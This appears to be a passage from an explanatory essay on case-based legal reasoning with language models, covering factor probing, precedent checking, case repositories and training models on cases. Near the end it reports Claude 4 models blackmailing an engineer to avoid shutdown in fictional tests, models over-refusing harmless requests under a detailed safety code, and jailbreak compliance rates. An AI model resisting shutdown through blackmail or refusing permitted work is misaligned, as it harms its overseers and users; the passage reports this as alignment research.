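Zhang and Ashley looked for CATO's 26 factors inside three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B. As a model processes a passage, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Zhang and Ashley trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations alone whether a passage contained a given factor.

They measured success by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen passage with the factor higher than a randomly chosen passage without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Classifiers that used all the activations from the best sampled layer had an AUC of at least 0.998 for every factor in every model.

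Zhang and Ashley then used sparse autoencoders, which break the activations into tens of thousands of candidate features, few of them active at once. The best single feature for each factor gave an AUC between 0.86 and 1.00. Five features chosen at random averaged between 0.53 and 0.58, so the high scores depended on finding the right feature. Deception (F26) was among the easiest factors to detect, and the use of restricted materials (F14) was the hardest.

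However, a classifier that used only individual words and pairs of adjacent words also scored almost perfectly. Language models had written the short passages to express particular factors, and the vocabulary alone was enough to identify most of them. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the tested models represent the idea of reverse engineering or just the words people use for it. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best detector both for information that someone could reverse-engineer (F16) and for information that the defendant did reverse-engineer (F25), which are different facts described in similar words.

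Zhang and Ashley suggest a better test, using passages that change the legal facts but not the wording, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures. They also propose suppressing a feature to see whether the model's answers depend on it. If the answers do, an auditor might eventually be able to check whether a model missed a factor while reading the description or lost it later.

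### When models compare the cases too

A model that can identify factors might go on to compare the cases by itself. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested this with pairs of invented trade secret cases, each with four CATO factors. They gave the models the factors directly, so the test involved no ascription. A symbolic program worked out the right answers to 253 instances of each of three tasks:

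- List every distinction between the new case and the precedent.
- Given one distinction and CATO's hierarchy, say whether a lawyer could emphasise it and whether the opponent could downplay it.
- List every significant distinction, meaning one that a lawyer could emphasise and the opponent could not downplay.

All the models listed the distinctions perfectly. The five models that reason step by step before answering scored from 65% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 92% (GPT-5) on identifying the role of a single distinction, and from 11% to 34% on finding all the significant distinctions. A version of Qwen3 without step-by-step reasoning scored 30% on the first of these two tasks and 0% on the second.

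Part of this collapse comes from the scoring, because an answer to the last task counted only if the whole list was right. The reasoning version of Qwen3 judged 79% of single distinctions correctly. At that rate it would get four in a row right about 38% of the time, close to the 34% it achieved. GPT-5 judged 92% correctly, which would give about 72%, but it scored below 34%. It must therefore also have had trouble putting the steps together.

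The models used more reasoning on the questions they got wrong. GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (word fragments) on its wrong answers about single distinctions and 3,081 on its right ones. Hard questions would lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so the longer reasoning need not be the cause of the mistakes. These models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may do much better. But a short program already applies these rules without error, so there is little reason to use a language model for the comparison.

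### Past cases without factors

In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) leave past cases as plain text and list factors only for the new case. A language model reads each past case and checks whether the new case's factors cover everything in it. If they do, the model picks out which of those factors the past case contains. A symbolic program then decides the new case, letting more specific past cases override less specific ones with the opposite outcome.

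The examples are credit card applications. Suppose a bank rejected one applicant for a limited credit history and approved another who had a limited history and a low income but a long, stable job. A new applicant has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank. The first case applies, but the second does not, because it involves job and income factors that aren't listed for the new applicant. The bank therefore rejects the application.

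The researchers compared this system with a single prompt that gave a model all the cases at once. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the one the symbolic method would give with perfect factor lists. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy. The ranges cover different default outcomes and, for the single prompt, different instructions.

| Factors in the new case | Model plus symbolic program | Single prompt |
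|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24–46% | 54–64% |
| 8 | 66–74% | 46–62% |
| 10 | 96–98% | 18–80% |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that symbolic reasoning matters more as the number of factors grows. But a tendency to answer "yes" can explain much of the improvement. The experiment had only ten factors, so a new case with all ten covers every past case, and a model that always answers "yes" is always right. With six factors, the new case covers only about one past case in sixteen, and the models said "yes" too often.

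The models were weakest at noticing when a description contained a factor that was not on the list. This matters for precedent generally, because a missed factor may be the one that lets a court distinguish a precedent. Even when a past case was relevant, the models extracted its factors correctly only about 80% of the time. The researchers had kept only descriptions from which a model had already recovered the right factors with the same kind of prompt, so the errors reflect inconsistent answers more than unclear descriptions.

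### Models propose and a program checks

These results support having a language model propose the factors and a symbolic program work out what follows from them. Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026), in *Machina Pauliana*, built such a system for a Dutch insolvency rule that lets the person administering a bankrupt estate cancel certain transactions that harmed creditors. They wrote the rule as a program, with help from lawyers. Language models answer the open-textured questions, such as whether the debtor knew or ought to have known that creditors would be harmed, and can consult earlier judgments to do so.

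Boven and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and a Mistral model on ten cases, and each got six or seven verdicts right. Most of the cases came from a journal that publishes noteworthy decisions, so they were harder than usual, and ten cases are too few to rank the models. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, the models scored at least 0.82 on whether a transaction was voluntary, but never above 0.25 on the questions about knowledge. They got no more verdicts right when given ten earlier judgments than when given none, although the judgments let them cite case law that a lawyer could check.

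The Mistral model treated a 2005 transaction as falling within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy, which would have created a presumption that the debtor knew of the harm. The program compared the dates and rejected the presumption. But in the same case, all three models found the debtor's knowledge unproven, whereas the court had treated it as established because nobody had sufficiently disputed it. The program could not detect this error and returned the wrong verdict.

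A strict checker can also reject legally sound inferences. *Know Your Limits* compares language models with a formal solver on questions about contracts, and finds that many such inferences do not follow formally unless someone adds assumptions missing from the text. If a model supplies those assumptions, a person has to check them as well as the factors.

### How a mistake passes through a valid proof

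Suppose the robot childminder is applying Monday's decision on another school night. The child has done the homework but mutters "whatever" when asked to lay the table. If the model does not count this as rude, the precedent requires the robot to allow television. If it does, the robot may refuse. Either way the proof is valid, and a father who checks only the lists of factors will find nothing wrong. Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon observe that much current work depends critically on this kind of yes-or-no ascription, which does not record how doubtful the answer was.

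Small error rates compound when a model has to judge many factors. If the court in *Mason* had relied on the plaintiff's security measures alone, its decision would bind in a new case only if that factor were present and 11 of the defendant's 13 factors were absent. A model that got each of these 12 judgements right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 12 right only about 78% of the time.

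The checker can identify the judgements on which a forced outcome depends. With Monday's precedent, a parent could then review only the labels for homework and rudeness, provided that the list contains every factor that matters.

Biased errors are harder to find. Suppose the model labels a remark "rude" when one child makes it and "tired" when another does. Each decision agrees with precedent, and an auditor who checks the records for consistency finds no fault, because the records contain only the labels. To expose the bias, the auditor would have to change only the child's name in the original descriptions and compare the labels the model gives. Even this test fails if the descriptions are already biased. A parent who reports that one child "snapped" and the other "was worn out" has largely chosen the labels before the model reads the description. A right to challenge the machine's facts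 would therefore have to cover the wording of the description.

### Whether moral factors are harder to agree on

Trade secret factors are easier to identify because courts and lawyers have discussed them for decades and ascription precedents settle some of the borderline questions. When a person checked 220 of Zhang and Ashley's passages without seeing the labels, the person's answers matched the labels on 217. That is impressive, but the passages were written to be clear, and unclear facts can lead to disputes like those in *Arco* and *Technicon*.

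Many moral factors are no harder to identify than these. People can usually agree on whether someone made a promise or whether a patient asked for confidentiality. Other factors, such as rudeness, cruelty and exploitation, both describe conduct and condemn it. Calling the muttered "whatever" rude already holds it against the child, so parents who disagree about the television may disagree for the same reason about whether the remark was rude. The law has such terms too, and the Dutch system did worst on the question of what a debtor "ought to have known". But a court has authority to settle the question for later cases. Parents could do the same by recording their decisions about what counts as rude.

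The parents could also replace "rude" with a plainer factor, such as "raised their voice". A model would make fewer mistakes about it, and the child could check it. But a child may raise their voice to warn a brother about a hot stove, so this factor does not always count against letting the child watch television. Rudeness nearly always does, which is why the parents argue about whether it was present.

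## Case law as guidance for language models

Words such as "harmful" and "fair" cause the same trouble as "rude", and AI companies use them in the written principles that guide their language models. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, one model compares pairs of answers using a list of principles, and developers use its preferences to train another model. Anthropic's researchers found that even a single principle, roughly "do what is good for humanity", worked surprisingly well. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the legal scholar Caputo (2026) notes their warning that the model must then interpret the phrase for itself, and that its interpretation probably depends on its training data and varies with language and era.

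Longer rules don't necessarily help. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that three models became less helpful with harmless requests when given a detailed safety code in their prompts. The code may have made them focus on alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

Researchers at the University of Washington propose adding collections of judged cases to written principles for AI. They argue that an AI policy the public can accept and audit "cannot rely on high-level guidelines alone".

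### Building a case repository

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, describe how to assemble such a collection, using requests for legal advice as their example. OpenAI funded the work. The process has four steps:

1. **Collect seed cases.** The team gathered 33 questions that someone might ask an AI system, many of them from a Reddit forum for legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that shows adverts and sells user data asks what its legal strategy should be.
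2. **Ask experts what matters.** In August 2023, 20 legal experts met online in six small groups. They discussed when each of five kinds of answer would be appropriate, from a warning about content policy to specific advice that cites laws. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operated, whether children played, what data it collected, whether its advertisers collected data too, and what its terms of service said.
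3. **Generate variants.** GPT-4 rewrites a seed case along one of these dimensions. In three versions of the game company's question, the advertisers collect no data, collect data but keep it to themselves, or collect data and share it with the company.
4. **Ask the public.** Crowd workers rate each kind of answer from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also correct cases that are unclear or make no sense.

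The experts' dimensions resemble HYPO's, but the process does not record which answer each value favours. With that information, one could check the public's ratings against each other. Suppose the experts agreed that specific advice becomes riskier as advertisers collect and share more data. If the public approved specific advice when advertisers share data but rejected it when they collect none, the ratings would conflict by *a fortiori* reasoning.

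The process also loses the reasons for the judgments. The experts explain their choices to each other at length, but a crowd worker who rates an answer 2 out of 5 doesn't have to say why. A model that consults the repository would have to guess which details mattered.

Because the cases stay outside the model, developers could use the same repository with several models and add new cases as they arise. Feng and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether a repository makes a model's answers better or more consistent.

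### Deciding from retrieved cases

Chen and Zhang, two of the same researchers, tested a related method on simpler decisions in *Case Law Grounding* (2023). They asked people and a language model to decide whether to keep or remove Reddit comments, and to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. They then compared decisions based on past cases with those based on written guidelines.

For each new comment or post, a program retrieves the 15 past ones with the most similar text. It measures similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The person or model then marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applicable, and the program derives the decision from the precedents' outcomes. The language model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, judged each retrieved case in a separate prompt.

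The study involved 35 Reddit users and 60 crowd workers. A decision counted as correct if it matched the forum moderators' decision or, for toxicity, a particular group's average rating. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate decisions were with cases than with guidelines.

| Whose judgments the decisions should match | Gain for people | Gain for the language model |
|---|---|---|
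| Moderators of r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Moderators of r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Moderators of r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| People who often see toxic posts but have not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| People who often see toxic posts and have been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These are large gains, although the human result for r/Coronavirus rests on a single batch of ten comments. They show that past decisions contain information that the guidelines omit, such as a forum's unwritten habits. The aim was to reproduce what the moderators or raters had already decided, so the gains do not show that decisions made with the cases were better in any other sense. In Lamond's terms, the cases had theoretical authority as evidence of a group's standards.

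Chen and Zhang also asked the human participants to make their own final decisions after looking at the retrieved cases. In four of the five groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. The improvement therefore came from holding people to the precedents they had chosen, not just from showing them relevant examples. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people discuss their personal conflicts. Free decisions there were 20 points more accurate than guideline-based ones. Chen and Zhang suggest that this forum may differ because its moderators tend to be lenient in ambiguous cases.

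The number of cases needed also varied. For two groups, accuracy levelled off after about three to five retrieved cases, while for r/Games it was still rising at ten. With only one or three cases, accuracy was unpredictable, perhaps because the retrieved set could easily leave out a relevant precedent.

### Agreeing on cases without agreeing on principles

Caputo argues that judges and language models both have to apply general words to situations nobody foresaw, and that both extrapolate from past examples. He therefore draws on legal theory. He compares Constitutional AI with Dworkin's account of law, and case repositories with the account given by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

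Under Dworkin's interpretivism, a judge first identifies the interpretations of the law that fit, meaning that they agree with most of the important precedents and state some principle of justice. Among these, the judge chooses the one that shows the community's law in its best moral light. The reason model's consistency requirement is a stricter and more exact version of fit, since it allows no conflict with any precedent. But it does not require a principle behind the decision, and it lets the court choose among consistent decisions.

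Sunstein doubts that people with different moral views can agree on general principles, and thinks that the law rarely needs them to. Lawyers instead reach what he calls incompletely theorised agreements, in which they accept a result and a narrow explanation for it while disagreeing about the deeper justification. In Caputo's example, people may agree that online services should treat children differently from adults without agreeing why. This approach is attractive for a language model that serves people with different moral views, because those people could agree on what it should do in particular cases without first agreeing on general moral principles.

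Sunstein also thinks that very general principles constrain judges less than precedents do. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld the forced sterilisation of a woman. Justice Holmes compared sterilisation with other burdens the state may impose. On Sunstein's reading, however, Holmes really relied on the principle of public welfare, which is so broad that it could support almost anything, and failed to test it against narrower principles that would explain the same precedents.

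Any two cases are alike in countless ways, so cases alone do not show which similarities matter. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son to do as he does. The boy cannot tell from the example alone which features of the act to copy. Examples from different communities may even seem to contradict each other, since some people show piety by uncovering their heads and others by covering them. Caputo concludes that we need both principles, to help identify the relevant similarities, and cases, to give the principles a definite meaning.

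Caputo also objects that case repositories let experts choose the relevant dimensions, which excludes the views of everyone who was not in the workshops. He proposes instead that members of the public choose principles and a language model generate cases to test them. Participants decide these cases and explain their decisions. If people who started from different principles give the same answer, that answer becomes a fixed point for the model to reason from. He would also add higher principles for resolving conflicts, for example to protect minority rights against majority opinion. He has not tested the scheme and says it needs experiments.

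Removing the experts seems a mistake for legal advice, where a member of the public may not know that a state's privacy law changes the answer. There is also a problem with treating matching answers as agreements. Suppose two people both think that a child who has done the homework and the chores may watch television on a school night. One thinks the homework (f1) is enough to outweigh the school night (g1), and the other thinks the chores (f2) are. The only ranking they share is

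{g1} < {f1, f2},

so they may disagree the next evening, when the child has done only the homework. Sunstein's agreements include a narrow explanation as well as a result, but Caputo's test for a fixed point looks only at the result. It therefore supports no more than the result model does. To get the stronger constraints of the reason model, the participants would also have to agree on the ground for each decision.

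### Using cases in training

In an article written mostly in 2024, Caputo, who now works with the Washington team, reported that nobody had yet used case repositories to train or align a language model. A project funded by the US National Science Foundation plans to build a system that cites precedents for its decisions and leaves a record people can audit. The research funding website FindGrants lists the project as running until September 2027.

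Jin and colleagues have trained small models using cases, though not from a repository that people had judged. They started from deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. They generated answers to harmful requests using either a detailed safety code or a few simple rules plus illustrative cases, then trained models on those answers. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests that an attacker had repeatedly reworded to get past the models' safeguards.

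| Training answers | Llama 3 8B | Deepthought 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 44.4% | 84.0% |
| Plain refusals | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0% | 79.9% |
| Reasoning from simple rules and cases | 30.5% | 78.6% |

The cases did better than the detailed rules on both models, although the difference on Deepthought was tiny. Plain refusals worked far better there, but they also made the models refuse many more harmless requests. No condition used simple rules without cases, so the improvement may have come from shortening the rules.

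Jin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This reduced compliance to 20.4% for Llama and 76.2% for Deepthought, and both models answered slightly more harmless requests than before training. But they compared this method only with other methods that used cases, so we can't use the further gain to compare cases with rules. The reward also did not depend on whether the model followed the cases. A model scored 1 for refusing with any reasoning, 0 for refusing without reasoning and −1 for complying.

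In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) provide better evidence about what a model learns from examples. The company's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, which reduced the rate of misconduct on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets of examples showed the right decision, so most of the improvement apparently came from the reasons.

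Even so, training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misconduct in separate, broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training the model to advise users facing ethical dilemmas, although these conversations looked much less like the tests, in which the AI itself faces the dilemma. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice improved the test results as much as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model also did better in the broader audits.

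The quality of the advice greatly affected the rate of misconduct on the tests. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to agree more closely with Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

This suggests that a modest number of well-explained cases can teach a model more than many near-copies of the test. It does not show that principles work better than cases, because each piece of advice is about a case. The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Their overall impression is that teaching principles and showing examples together works best. They do not fully understand why their methods work, and they experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models.

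Anthropic's method also reverses the usual direction of case law. The researchers divided the constitution into sections, generated the dilemmas from them, and then corrected the answers to match the constitution. A common law court can learn from a hard case that an old rule needs an exception, but no step in this procedure lets a case change the constitution.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The 2025 versions of the Spec illustrated many of its principles with sample conversations that paired a better reply with a worse one. Such examples can clarify a vague principle, but they work more like illustrations in a statute than like precedents, because the principle remains the authority.

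### Checking an answer against the cases

These schemes do only parts of what the reason model does:

| Scheme | Does it store reasons? | Does it rank reasons? | Can it detect a decision that contradicts its cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case repositories | It stores relevant dimensions, but no reason for each rating | No | No |
| Case Law Grounding | No, only which precedents someone selected | No | No |
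| Caputo's combined scheme | Yes, as participants' explanations | It ranks some principles | It specifies no test |
| Training by Jin and colleagues | Only in the training answers | No | No |
| Training by Kutasov and colleagues | Only in the training answers | No | No |
| Reason model | Yes, as the ground of each decision | Yes | Yes, once someone has identified the factors |

Suppose a forum moderator keeps a comment because it answers another member's question, even though it links to a private chat server. A later comment also answers a question and links to a server, and has no other relevant features. Under the reason model, the moderator must keep this comment too, because removing it would rank the link above the answer. With Case Law Grounding, the moderator can mark the earlier comment as not applicable and rely on another case in which a comment was removed. Chen and Zhang ask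 only whether a past case is a good precedent, to save the labour of explaining why. An auditor can therefore see which cases the moderator selected, but not whether the two comments differed in a relevant way.

Developers could add the reason model's check to Case Law Grounding by asking moderators to record the reason for each decision. This would be easy for new decisions, but a forum with thousands of old removals would need much more work to add reasons to them. For old removals, developers could use the result model instead, though someone would still have to identify the factors in each case.

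Training a model on cases makes it harder to check its answers against precedent, because the model no longer has a separate list of cases to cite. Its developers could still keep the cases and their grounds in a database and have an ordinary program compare the model's answers with them, at least where the precedents force an outcome.
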